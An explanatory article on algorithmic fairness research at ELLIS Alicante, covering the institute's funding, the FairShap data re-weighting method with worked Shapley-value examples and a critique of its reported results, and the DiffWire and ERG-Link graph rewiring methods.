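# Algorithmic fairness research at ELLIS Alicante

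## The research group and how it measures fairness

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a part of machine learning, study whether a model's predictions treat social groups differently, how large the difference is and how to reduce it. This matters most when a prediction informs a decision about a person, such as a loan or a diagnosis. ELLIS Alicante, a small non-profit research foundation in Alicante, Spain, is one of the groups working on it. Since 2022, its director, Nuria Oliver, has published several methods with Adrián Arnaiz-Rodríguez, until recently a doctoral student there, and other co-authors who vary from paper to paper. Some of these methods re-weight a model's training data or change the links in a graph, and another corrects a side effect of averaging several neural networks.

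### The institute and its funders

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a research network founded in 2018, with 41 units in 17 countries, according to ELLIS Alicante's *2025 Annual Report*. Nuria Oliver co-founded the Alicante unit in 2020. In the keynote talk *Towards a fairer world*, Oliver (2025) described it as the only ELLIS unit that began from scratch as a non-profit foundation for responsible AI. Fairness is one of several topics the unit studies, and Oliver is better known for other work. Spain's science ministry gave Oliver its 2025 national research award in mathematics and information technology chiefly for work on human behavior and human–machine interaction, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver receives the 2025 National Research Award* (2026).

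The foundation had nine employees at the end of 2025, six of them doctoral or postdoctoral researchers. It recorded €747,653 in grants and donations for 2025, about half of which (€370,330) came from the regional government, the Generalitat Valenciana. Intel gave €141,471, and the foundation of the bank Banco Sabadell gave €103,628. Another €103,018 came from the European Union through ELIAS, a project on sustainable AI in which the Alicante group works on algorithmic discrimination, among other things. Smaller private donors gave the rest. These figures come from ELLIS Alicante's audited accounts, *Cuentas anuales 2025*. The regional grant fell €40,000 short of the plan, and the foundation had to limit some of its planned activities.

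Intel sells hardware for AI, so its funding raises the question of who sets the research agenda. The accounts class Intel's contributions as unrestricted gifts with open intellectual property. However, on its page *Strategic Partnerships Powering Human-Centric AI*, ELLIS Alicante offers prospective funders "opportunities to shape research priorities" while also promising independent research.

### The people and the papers

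Only Oliver and Arnaiz-Rodríguez co-wrote all five main papers. Arnaiz-Rodríguez trained as a computer engineer in Burgos, defended a doctoral thesis at the University of Alicante in September 2025 and stayed on at the institute as a postdoctoral researcher. Oliver was the principal supervisor, and the second was Manuel Gómez Rodríguez of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, where Arnaiz-Rodríguez also did a research stay.

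The other co-authors vary by subject. Francisco Escolano co-wrote the graph method DiffWire and the first preprint of FairShap, the data re-weighting method. Georgina Curto, of the University of Notre Dame in the United States, worked on unequal access to information in social networks. Kajetan Schweighofer and Sepp Hochreiter, of Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, worked on the study of neural-network ensembles. Gómez Rodríguez co-wrote a paper on dividing decisions between people and algorithms. Arnaiz-Rodríguez has also written on AI and Spanish labor law with Javier Losada-Carreño.

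A paper's publication stage affects how far readers can rely on its results. Authors can post a preprint without peer review, workshops usually review more lightly than full conferences, and the large conferences reject most submissions. The table below follows the publication list in ELLIS Alicante's *Adrián Arnaiz-Rodríguez*; a dash means the list has no entry for that stage.

| Paper | Preprint | Workshop | Full conference |
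|---|---|---|---|
| DiffWire | – | – | LoG 2022 |
| FairShap | 2023 | ICLR 2024 | – |
| Structural Group Unfairness | 2023, as *Algorithms for Social Justice* | WWW 2024 | ICWSM 2025 |
| The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles | – | – | ICML 2025 |
| Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks | – | ECML-PKDD 2025 | – |

ICML and ICLR are two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and ECML-PKDD is a large European one. LoG (Learning on Graphs) is a younger, specialized meeting. WWW and ICWSM cover the web and social media. FairShap is the group's most direct attempt to make a trained classifier fairer, but three years after the first preprint, the list still has only a workshop version of it.

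### Three gaps, computed on one loan example

To test a model for group fairness, a researcher splits people into groups by a protected attribute, such as sex, age or race. The researcher then compares the model's predictions with the true outcomes to see how often the model is right or wrong in each group. Individual fairness, a separate tradition, concerns whether a model treats similar individuals alike. The Alicante papers mostly do not cover it.

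The researchers measure fairness mainly with two rates. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it labels positive. In an invented example, a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loans for two groups of 100 applicants each, and "positive" means that the applicant would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
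|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, approved | 54 | 28 |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, approved | 8 | 6 |
| True positive rate | 54/60 = 0.90 | 28/40 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 8/40 = 0.20 | 6/60 = 0.10 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 62/100 = 0.62 | 34/100 = 0.34 |

*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) defines three gaps between an advantaged group and a disadvantaged one. Zero is the fair value for each gap.

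The **statistical parity gap** is the difference between the shares of the two groups that receive the positive prediction, regardless of their true outcomes. Here it is 0.62 − 0.34 = 0.28.

The **equal opportunity gap** is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates, 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. It covers only applicants who would repay, who have a 90% chance of getting a loan in group A and a 70% chance in group B.

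The **equalized odds gap** also accounts for the people who would default. It is the average of the difference between the two groups' true positive rates and the difference between their false positive rates, or ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.15.

For a sense of scale, Schweighofer and colleagues flag gaps above 0.05, so this lender would fail on all three counts.

The group's papers don't all calculate the equalized odds gap the same way. Schweighofer and colleagues take the absolute value of each difference before averaging. The FairShap preprint, *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, 2023), averages the signed differences. In the loan example both versions give 0.15, because both differences favor group A. But suppose the lender approved 24 of group B's 60 future defaulters instead of 6. Group B's false positive rate would then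 be 0.40, and the two differences would be +0.20 and −0.20. The signed average would be zero, while the absolute version would give 0.20. A model can therefore get a perfect score on the signed formula even though it has quite different error rates for the two groups, so readers should check which formula each paper uses before comparing their equalized odds figures.

Researchers also have to choose how to define the groups they compare. In the ensemble study, they reduced every protected attribute to two values. They counted people as old from the age of 40 and split race into white and non-white. This simplifies the arithmetic but hides any differences within each category. Oliver and three co-authors criticized this practice in a position paper, *The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise*, presented at the same 2025 conference that published the ensemble study.

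### Why the measures can conflict

In the example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. These shares are the groups' base rates, and when they differ, a lender generally cannot bring every gap to zero at once.

Suppose the lender improves the model for group B until it matches group A's true positive rate of 0.90 and false positive rate of 0.20. The lender now approves 36 of the 40 people in group B who would repay and 12 of the 60 who would default. The equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps are both zero. Yet the lender approves 48 people from group B and 62 from group A, so the statistical parity gap is 0.14.

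The algebra is short. A group's approval rate equals its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times the remainder. If both groups have the same error rates, then

statistical parity gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (base rate of A − base rate of B).

With the numbers above, the statistical parity gap is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the true and false positive rates are equal. In the second case, the lender approves repayers and defaulters equally often, so its decisions are no better than random. A model that better separates repayers from defaulters has a larger gap, and one that made no errors would have a gap of 0.20, the full difference in base rates.

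Equal opportunity is easier to reconcile with statistical parity. The lender could approve 62 people from group B, 36 who would repay and 26 who would default. Both gaps would then be zero, but the false positive rate would rise to 0.43 in group B, compared with 0.20 in group A, giving an equalized odds gap of about 0.12. The 26 defaults would also hurt the lender and may well hurt the borrowers. Schweighofer and colleagues note that a model that satisfies one of these conditions does not necessarily produce fair outcomes in the world.

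None of the three gaps measures a further criterion that statisticians call sufficiency, which requires that a positive prediction mean the same thing in both groups. Under the original model, 87% of the approved applicants in group A would repay (54 of 62), compared with 82% in group B (28 of 34). After the lender equalizes the error rates to satisfy equalized odds, group A stays at 87% but group B drops to 75% (36 of 48), which widens the difference from 5 points to 12. Schweighofer and colleagues cite two 2017 papers on conflicts between fairness criteria, one by Alexandra Chouldechova and one by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors.

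So somebody has to choose a measure. Statistical parity suits a person who thinks the base rates reflect past injustice, or who distrusts the records. That distrust is often reasonable, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Equal opportunity and equalized odds treat the recorded outcomes as correct and require only that errors fall evenly across groups. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver built FairShap for these two measures, and rank them as stronger notions of fairness than statistical parity. Equalized odds is stronger than equal opportunity, since any model that meets the first condition also meets the second. But neither is stronger than statistical parity in this sense, because a model can meet both and still fail statistical parity. The corrected loan model has an equalized odds gap of zero and a statistical parity gap of 0.14.

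### Where a correction can act

A developer who finds such a gap can intervene in the data (pre-processing), the training procedure (in-processing) or the decision rule (post-processing). Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver note that a developer may combine them.

**Pre-processing** changes the data before a model learns from it. The lender might remove faulty records, or give more weight to past borrowers from group B who repaid. FairShap is a pre-processing method that weights each training example by how much it contributes to a fairness measure. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver argue that legislators and other non-specialists find such corrections easier to understand. The most obvious change is to delete the protected attribute, which is called fairness through unawareness. Many researchers distrust this approach because other variables can act as proxies for the deleted attribute. However, visiting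 doctoral student Benedikt Höltgen and Oliver found in 2025 that it can reduce discrimination without necessarily making the model less accurate, according to ELLIS Alicante.

**In-processing** changes how the model learns. Usually, the developer adds a fairness term to the quantity that training minimizes, so that a wide gap between groups in the lender's model increases that quantity, just as a wrong prediction does. None of the five papers proposes this kind of correction. DiffWire comes closest because it also acts during training, adjusting the links of a graph inside a neural network, but it is designed to classify graphs better rather than to narrow a gap between social groups.

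**Post-processing** changes the rule that turns a trained model's scores into decisions, without changing the model itself. The lender could lower the cut-off score for group B until 90% of the group's creditworthy applicants get a loan. Schweighofer and colleagues use a correction of this type, which Moritz Hardt and co-authors published in 2016, to offset the uneven gains from averaging several networks. The model doesn't need retraining, but the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision and treat equal scores differently because of it. The method in the paper on matching tasks also applies at the decision stage, where it divides decisions between a person and an algorithm, though its goal is better decisions overall rather than a smaller gap.

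ERG-Link, the method in the Structural Group Unfairness paper, fits this scheme only loosely. It adds links to a social network to give isolated groups better access to information. The method is closest to pre-processing because it changes data, but the altered network is the final result and need not feed a classifier. Without predictions, there are no true or false positives to count, so Arnaiz-Rodríguez, Curto and Oliver measure a group's disadvantage by its distance from the rest of the network.

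## Re-weighting training data with FairShap

FairShap, the group's pre-processing method, assigns a weight to each training example. A developer computes the weights once and can then train any model that accepts weighted examples. In the lender's case, a record that pushes the model toward refusing creditworthy people in group B might get a weight close to zero.

FairShap builds on data valuation, research on how much each training example contributes to a model. In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to measure what each example adds to a model's accuracy. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver replaced accuracy with the equal opportunity gap or the equalized odds gap.

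### The Shapley value of a training example

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. In data valuation the members are training examples. The earnings of a subset S, written v(S), are the score that a model trained only on S gets on a reference set of labelled data. With n training examples, the value of example i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

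The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The square bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of size |S|, so the formula averages within each size and then across sizes. Another way to get the same number is to add the examples one at a time, record the change in the score when i is added, and average over all possible orders.

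FairShap depends on two properties of this rule. All the examples' values add up to the score of the full training set, and an example's value for the sum or difference of two scores is the sum or difference of its values for each score. A fairness gap is a difference between two groups' rates, so an example's value for the gap is its value for one group's rate minus its value for the other's.

Nobody can compute the formula directly on a real dataset. As Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver explain in an earlier version of the preprint, it requires training and testing a model on every subset, and n examples have 2ⁿ subsets. For the 700 training examples in their smallest test, that is about 10²¹⁰ models. Other researchers estimate the values from a random sample of orders, but this still requires training a model many times.

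### The nearest-neighbour shortcut

In 2019, Ruoxi Jia and co-authors found a fast, exact solution for the k-nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier labels a new case by a vote among the k most similar training examples, so it needs no training. FairShap uses their calculation.

For each person in the reference set, the algorithm sorts the N training examples from nearest to farthest. Let mᵢ be 1 if the i-th nearest example has the same label as that person and 0 if it does not. The farthest example gets

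Φ_N = m_N / N

and the algorithm then works inward, one example at a time:

Φᵢ = Φᵢ₊₁ + (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁) / max(k, i)

The value changes only where the label changes between one example and the next, and it changes most close to the reference person.

Three training examples and k = 1 are enough to illustrate the whole method. Examples 1 and 3 are positive and example 2 is negative. The reference set has one positive person from group A, the advantaged group, and one from group B.

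For the person in group A, the order from nearest to farthest is 1, 2, 3. Example 3 has the right label and gets 1/3. Example 2 has the wrong label and gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. Example 1 gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The long method also gives 5/6 for example 1. The examples can arrive in six orders, and in five of them adding example 1 produces a correct prediction where there was none before. The exception is 3, 1, 2, where example 3 has already produced one.

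For the person in group B, the order is 2, 3, 1. Example 1 is now the farthest and gets 1/3. Example 3 has the same label, so it also gets 1/3. Example 2 gets 1/3 − 1 = −2/3.

With a larger reference set, the algorithm would average each example's contributions over the people with positive labels in group A, and separately over those in group B. These averages are the example's contributions to each group's true positive rate. The algorithm would then subtract group A's average from group B's.

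| Training example | Label | Value for A | Value for B | B minus A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | negative | −1/6 | −2/3 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | positive | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 3 |

The differences add up to −1, which is correct because the nearest-neighbour classifier gets the person in group A right and the person in group B wrong.

The algorithm turns the differences into weights by rescaling them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then multiplying them all by a constant that makes the average weight 1. (The printed formula has the unscaled value in the numerator, which is probably a mistake because it would produce negative weights here.) The developer then trains the final model on the weighted data.

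Example 3 receives all the weight, even though it contributes nothing to the gap, because the other two examples make the gap worse. A model trained on example 3 alone would label everybody positive, which would eliminate the equal opportunity gap but leave the model unable to tell the two classes apart.

For the equalized odds gap, the algorithm also averages over the actual negatives in each group. It gets an example's value for the false positive rate by subtracting its value for the true negative rate from 1/n.

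### Tests on credit, income and reoffending data

In tests published in 2023 and 2024, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver used three datasets that are common in fairness research: German Credit (1,000 people, good or bad credit risk), Adult (48,842 people, income above or below $50,000) and COMPAS (5,278 criminal defendants, reoffended or not). They split each dataset at random 50 times, with 70% for training, 15% for the reference set and 15% for testing. The model was a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees.

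They compared FairShap with six other methods. Two of these also assign weights before training: group re-weighting, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, and Shapley values for accuracy alone. The others were the post-processing method of Hardt and co-authors, a method that learns weights during training, one that alters features and labels, and one based on influence functions, which use a trained model's derivatives to estimate the effect of removing a training example.

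Group re-weighting, the simplest method, divides the training data into four cells by group and label. It uses only the number of examples in each cell to calculate the weights that would make group and label statistically independent. In the Adult dataset, women who earn over $50,000 get a weight of about 2.2, and men who earn that much get about 0.8.

The table below gives the equalized odds gap and the macro-F1 score, which averages a score for each class so a model cannot do well by ignoring the rarer class. The FairShap columns use its equalized odds values.

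| Dataset and attribute | Gap, uncorrected | Gap, group re-weighting | Gap, FairShap | Macro-F1, uncorrected | Macro-F1, group re-weighting | Macro-F1, FairShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 0.185 | 0.123 | 0.002 | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.477 |
| German Credit, age | 0.345 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.353 |
| Adult, sex | 0.278 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.683 |
| Adult, race | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
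| COMPAS, sex | 0.199 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.662 | 0.660 | 0.659 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.218 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.658 | 0.646 | 0.646 |

FairShap greatly reduces the average gap in every row. On Adult and COMPAS, it lowers accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points at most. But group re-weighting does about as well on both datasets. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver acknowledge in the workshop version that this simple method is "very competitive".

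The likely reason for the similarity is that both methods favor the same kinds of examples. On German Credit, FairShap gives higher values to women with good credit than to men with good credit, and higher values to men with bad credit than to women with bad credit. Group re-weighting also raises the weights of women with good credit and men with bad credit. Unlike group re-weighting, FairShap distinguishes between individuals with the same group and label, but on Adult this makes no visible difference to the result.

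The version of FairShap designed for a particular fairness gap doesn't always reduce that gap the most. On the COMPAS dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, re-weighting with the equalized odds values leaves an equalized odds gap of 0.036, while the equal opportunity values reduce that gap to 0.007.

### The 93-fold improvement on German Credit

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver's most striking claim is that, on German Credit by sex, the equalized odds gap is 93 times smaller than the uncorrected model's, falling from 0.185 to 0.002. The reported spread on the 0.002 is ±0.031, about fifteen times the figure itself, so the ratio means very little.

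The dataset is also too small to measure such a gap. Each test split has 150 people, of whom about 16 are women with bad credit. If the model changes its prediction for one of them, the women's false positive rate moves by about 0.06 and the equalized odds gap by about 0.03.

A second problem is that the model predicts poorly even without re-weighting. Since 70% of the people in German Credit are good risks, a lender who approved everybody would be right 70% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.41 and no gap on any of the three measures. The uncorrected model in the test by sex does no better, with an accuracy of 0.697. With FairShap by age, accuracy is 0.681 and macro-F1 is 0.353, both below the lender's. So the weighted model may have closed the gap much as it did in the three-example case, by approving nearly everyone.

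The macro-F1 figure is doubtful, because a model with an accuracy of 0.681 on this dataset can't score below about 0.40 under the paper's definition. The software may have recorded a zero whenever the model predicted no bad risks.

The influence-function results on German Credit are identical to those of the uncorrected model in every figure. This suggests that the method left the data unchanged, which makes it a weak comparison on this dataset.

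### Gaps that cancel

FairShap's equalized odds formula averages signed differences, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, as in the loan example. The appendix repeats this formula for two groups and uses absolute values only for protected attributes with more than two. The results confirm that the evaluation also used the signed formula. With absolute values, the equalized odds gap can't be less than half the equal opportunity gap, but on COMPAS by race, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver report an equal opportunity gap of 0.036 and an equalized odds gap of 0.004.

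These two averages imply that the false positive rates differ by at least 0.028 in the opposite direction. The gap would therefore be at least 0.032 if it were computed from absolute differences, eight times the published figure. This is still far below the uncorrected model's 0.218, so FairShap does reduce the disparity on COMPAS, though by less than the table shows.

Gaps can also cancel between splits. On German Credit by sex, the 50 gaps average 0.002, with a reported standard deviation of 0.031. If none of the gaps were negative, the standard deviation could be at most about 0.018, even allowing for rounding, so splits favoring women must have offset splits favoring men. A lender deploys one model, not the average of 50, so the typical size of the gap matters more than its average. The comparison uses the same signed measure for every method, so it doesn't obviously favor FairShap, but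 it makes all the methods look fairer than they are.

The signs matter mathematically because Shapley values for a difference can be calculated by subtraction, a rule that does not carry over to absolute values. A version of FairShap that targets the absolute gap therefore needs more than the subtraction in the worked example.

### Removing examples instead of weighting them

A developer can also use the values to delete examples. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver ranked the training examples from most harmful to most helpful for fairness and removed them in steps of 0.5%, up to 15% of the data, training a new model at each step. They compared FairShap's two sets of values with random removal, influence functions and the accuracy-based values. They trained 45,000 models in total, over 50 splits of the three datasets with two protected attributes each.

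Removing about 5% of COMPAS or 10% of German Credit clearly improved fairness. Influence functions worked well on Adult but poorly on COMPAS and German Credit. This test supports valuing individual records more strongly than the re-weighting test does, because group re-weighting can't identify which records to remove. However, the comparison did not include a simple rule such as removing random examples from the cells that group re-weighting would give less weight.

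### Faces and an outside reference set

In the tabular tests, the reference set came from the same biased data as the training set. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver also argue that a small, balanced reference set could help correct a large, biased training set. They tested this on a neural network that classifies faces as male or female, where sex is both the label and the protected attribute.

The researchers first trained the network on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and then on LFWA, another face dataset in which only 22% of the training images show women. The reference set came from FairFace, which has a more even mix of people. They measured distances between images using the network's internal numerical representation of each face.

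| Training data | Accuracy | Women classified correctly | Men classified correctly | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFWA, unweighted | 0.772 | 0.635 | 0.896 | 0.26 |
| LFWA, accuracy-based weights | 0.793 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.09 |
| LFWA, FairShap weights | 0.799 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.03 |
| FairFace | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.007 |

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver tested all four networks on FairFace images. FairShap reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.03 and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Women gained about 15 points and men lost about 8. Weights based on accuracy alone closed most of the gap, so much of the benefit probably comes from the balanced reference set rather than the fairness measure. In this test, FairShap's target is the average of the rates of correct classification for women and men, which can be high even if the two rates differ. The results include no measure of spread.

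The FairFace reference set has 17,349 images and the LFWA training set has only 9,525, so the experiment doesn't test whether a small, fair dataset can correct a large one. Someone with that many balanced and labelled images could train on them directly. The last row suggests that this would work much better, although that network learned from a larger part of FairFace. The test on tabular data is more encouraging for small reference sets. As the reference set shrank from 100% to 5% of the available data, average results stayed stable and only the variation between runs grew.

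### Speed and the choice of model

On an ordinary laptop processor, FairShap took about a thousandth of a second to value the German Credit dataset, 0.06 seconds for COMPAS and 12.7 seconds for Adult. A synthetic dataset of 100,000 examples with 18 features took 47.8 seconds. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver found FairShap's speed competitive with that of the other methods up to about 30,000 examples. Above that size, group re-weighting and the method that learns weights during training were faster.

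For a single reference person, the time needed for the nearest-neighbour calculation grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the size of the training set. If the reference set grows along with the training set, the total time grows slightly faster than the square of the dataset's size. The algorithm also stores one number for each pair of training and reference examples, which is about 250 million numbers for the Adult dataset.

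This speed depends on the nearest-neighbour model, and the values are exact only for that model. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver call FairShap model-agnostic because the weights don't depend on which model the developer trains afterward. But an example that helps a nearest-neighbour classifier may not help a neural network equally. The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance, so rescaling or re-encoding the features can change them. The support for using the values with other models is empirical, and on tabular data it comes only from gradient boosting.

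### Later work and a name clash

The clearest outside use of FairShap is in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards* (Naggita and LaChance, 2025), which studies the weaknesses of data valuation. Keziah Naggita and Julienne LaChance deleted some entries from nine tabular datasets and filled them in again with 12 standard methods. The ranking of examples by value changed significantly with the filling method. In one case, the correlation between two rankings of the same data was only 0.32, where 1 would mean identical order. They also found that removing low-value examples often made the classes less balanced, and that some valuation methods gave lower values to people from underrepresented groups.

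Naggita and LaChance showed this instability for leave-one-out (which removes one example at a time), Banzhaf values (a related rule from game theory) and two sampling-based Shapley methods, but their result does not cover FairShap. FairShap avoids one source of instability because it uses no random sampling. But filling in missing entries changes the distances between examples, so its rankings could well shift too.

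Naggita and LaChance used FairShap only in their fairness experiment, on German Credit and a dataset of Indian liver patients, where they kept or removed examples according to their FairShap values instead of re-weighting them. They report in the appendix that the gap between the sexes varied with the method for filling in missing data. On the liver data, removing low-value examples reduced the gap under FairShap's two signed fairness measures but made the sexes less evenly represented. A variant based on absolute equalized odds left the gap about the same. These results give the pruning test some independent support, but they also show that a smaller gap can come with fewer examples from the smaller group.

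Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues took a different approach to the same problem in *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning*. They proposed FADO, a method that values examples for both performance and fairness using a measure based on entropy, which quantifies statistical uncertainty.

A newer, unrelated method has almost the same name. *FairSHAP* (Zhu, Bian and You, 2026) uses Shapley values to find which features of an example, such as a person's income or occupation, contribute most to unfair predictions. It then changes those features by matching the example with similar ones from the other group. The Alicante method changes only how much each example counts. Zhu and colleagues presented their work at AISTATS, a large conference on AI and statistics, so results and citations for "FairSHAP" from 2026 onward may not refer to the Alicante method.

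## Changing the links in a graph: DiffWire and ERG-Link

FairShap treats each person as a separate row of data. In a social network, what people can find out also depends on whom they know. The group has two methods that change the links in a graph: DiffWire, which aims for more accurate classification, and ERG-Link, which aims for fairer access to information. Both use a distance between nodes called effective resistance.

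### Graph neural networks and bottlenecks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as people and their friendships, or atoms and their chemical bonds. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers describing each node. In each layer, it combines a node's numbers with those of the nodes linked to it to produce a new list. The network can use the final lists to label single nodes (node classification) or the whole graph (graph classification).

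In a path of three nodes, a–b–c, information from c reaches b after one layer and a after two. Larger graphs may need many layers, and the number of nodes that feed into each list can then grow exponentially while the list stays the same length. In 2021 Uri Alon and Eran Yahav named the resulting loss of information oversquashing. It tends to be worse at bottlenecks, where only a few links connect two large parts of a graph. Extra layers can also cause oversmoothing, where the lists of different nodes become too similar to tell apart. Graph rewiring adds, removes or re-weights links to ease these problems.

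### Effective resistance on a three-node path

The usual distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest route. Effective resistance, an idea from electrical engineering, takes every route into account. It is the resistance you would measure between two nodes if each link were a one-ohm resistor. On the path a–b–c, the effective resistance is 1 between a and b, 1 between b and c, and 2 between a and c.

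Now add a link between a and c. Every pair has a direct route of length 1 and a detour of length 2, and the rule for parallel resistors gives

R = 1 / (1/1 + 1/2) = 2/3

for all three pairs. The shortest route from a to b is still one link, but their effective resistance has fallen from 1 to 2/3 because there is now a second route.

Effective resistance is also proportional to commute time, the average number of steps a random walker needs to get from one node to the other and back. Dividing the commute time by the sum of all the nodes' link counts gives the resistance. On the path, the round trip between a and c takes 8 steps on average and the link counts add up to 4, so the resistance is 2.

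*Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance* (Black, Wan and colleagues, 2023) connected this distance to oversquashing. The paper proved an upper limit on how much one node's initial numbers can affect another node's list after a given number of layers. The limit falls as the effective resistance between the two nodes rises.

### The two DiffWire layers

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Begga and colleagues (2022), in *DiffWire*, start from an inequality that László Lovász published in 1993:

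|CT(u,v)/vol − (1/d_u + 1/d_v)| ≤ (1/λ₂) × (2/d_min)

CT(u,v) is the commute time between nodes u and v, and vol is the sum of all link counts, so the first term is the effective resistance. The nodes have d_u and d_v links, and d_min is the smallest link count in the graph. The spectral gap, λ₂, is computed from the pattern of links and is small when a graph has a tight bottleneck. The larger the spectral gap, the less the effective resistance between two nodes can differ from an estimate based only on their link counts.

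On the path, the spectral gap is 1 and the right-hand side is 2. Adding the link a–c raises the gap to 1.5 and lowers the right-hand side to 2/3. In a very well-connected graph, effective resistance therefore adds little information to a count of links.

DiffWire has one layer for each side of the inequality. The **commute-time layer** (CT-Layer) uses a small neural network to give every node a position. One term in the training loss pulls linked nodes together, and a second keeps them all from landing on the same spot. The distances between positions approximate commute times, and the layer multiplies the weight of each existing link by the distance between its ends. Links with high resistance therefore get more weight. For example, if a single link joins two triangles, that link has a resistance of 1 and the six others have 2/3 each.

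The **spectral-gap layer** (GAP-Layer) sorts the nodes into two clusters and then adjusts the weights of existing links to make the spectral gap smaller, while keeping the graph close to the original. This weakens the links between the clusters. Many other rewiring methods make the gap larger. *FoSR* (2022), for instance, does so by adding links. But *GNNs Getting ComFy* (2025) proves, for a simple random graph with two communities, that the communities are weaker when the gap is larger. When the communities match the labels, weakening them makes classification less accurate.

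Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend the commute-time layer for graphs with a tight bottleneck, where the resistances are informative, and the spectral-gap layer for graphs with many links between communities. After training, both layers can re-weight new graphs, whereas many earlier methods need separate tuning for each graph. The researchers call DiffWire "parameter-free", though the formula for the spectral-gap layer includes a constant that sets how strongly to shrink the gap.

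### Accuracy gains on social graphs

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues added each layer to the same base network and tested the resulting networks on graph classification, with ten random splits of each dataset. They compared the layers with three earlier rewiring methods: k-NN, which links nodes with similar features; DIGL, which is based on diffusion; and SDRF, which uses a geometric measure called curvature to find bottlenecks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

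| Dataset | No rewiring | Best earlier method | Commute-time layer | Spectral-gap layer (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-B (online discussions) | 66.5 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| IMDB-B (actors' collaborations) | 60.8 | 59.4 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| COLLAB (scientists' collaborations) | 58.0 | 58.3 | 69.9 | 65.9 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 84.2 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| PROTEINS | 74.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 75.3 |
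| Synthetic communities | 53.0 | 56.9 | 81.4 | 92.3 |
| Synthetic random graphs | 81.9 | 81.9 | 79.1 | 82.3 |

The gains are large on the three social datasets, where the nodes have no features and the network must rely on the links. On REDDIT-B, however, DIGL already achieved most of the improvement. The commute-time layer is only 2.4 points better than DIGL, and both results have a standard deviation above 4 points. On PROTEINS neither layer gains much, and k-NN does better than both.

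The comparison may also put SDRF at a disadvantage. SDRF did worse than no rewiring on six of the seven datasets, but Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used the same main settings for it on every dataset, although they note that the best values depend heavily on the graph. *The Effectiveness of Curvature-Based Rewiring and the Role of Hyperparameters in GNNs* (2024) later attributed most of SDRF's reported gains to well-chosen settings rather than to the new links.

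In a smaller test on node classification, the commute-time layer helped or hurt depending on how the researchers used it. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, a one-layer graph neural network was 82.0% accurate. Adding the learned positions as extra features raised accuracy to 83.7%, but replacing the original links with the learned matrix lowered it to 68.0%. About 81% of Cora's links join papers with the same label, and the layer gives more weight to links between communities, which probably join papers with different labels. On Wisconsin, where only about 20% of links join nodes with the same label, the learned matrix raised accuracy from 68.1% to 79.1%.

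A later study of other rewiring methods, *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025), found a similar difference between the two tasks. Rewiring relieved bottlenecks in graph-classification datasets, but it was often useless or harmful for node classification, where the datasets had little oversquashing before rewiring.

### Later work on effective resistance

Black and colleagues agree that DiffWire is effective, but they argue that lower total resistance can't be the reason, because re-weighting leaves the resistances between nodes about the same. In the two-triangle example, the bridge keeps its weight of 1 while the other links drop to 2/3, so the layer strengthens the bridge only relative to the rest. Their own method instead adds links to reduce the graph's total resistance. It beat SDRF and performed about as well as FoSR.

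Other researchers have continued this work. *Effective Resistance Rewiring* (2026) targets pairs of nodes with high resistance but limits the number of new links, because a denser graph can increase oversmoothing. *RAwR* (2026) reduces the average effective resistance and reports the best average rank among the rewiring methods it compares on node classification.

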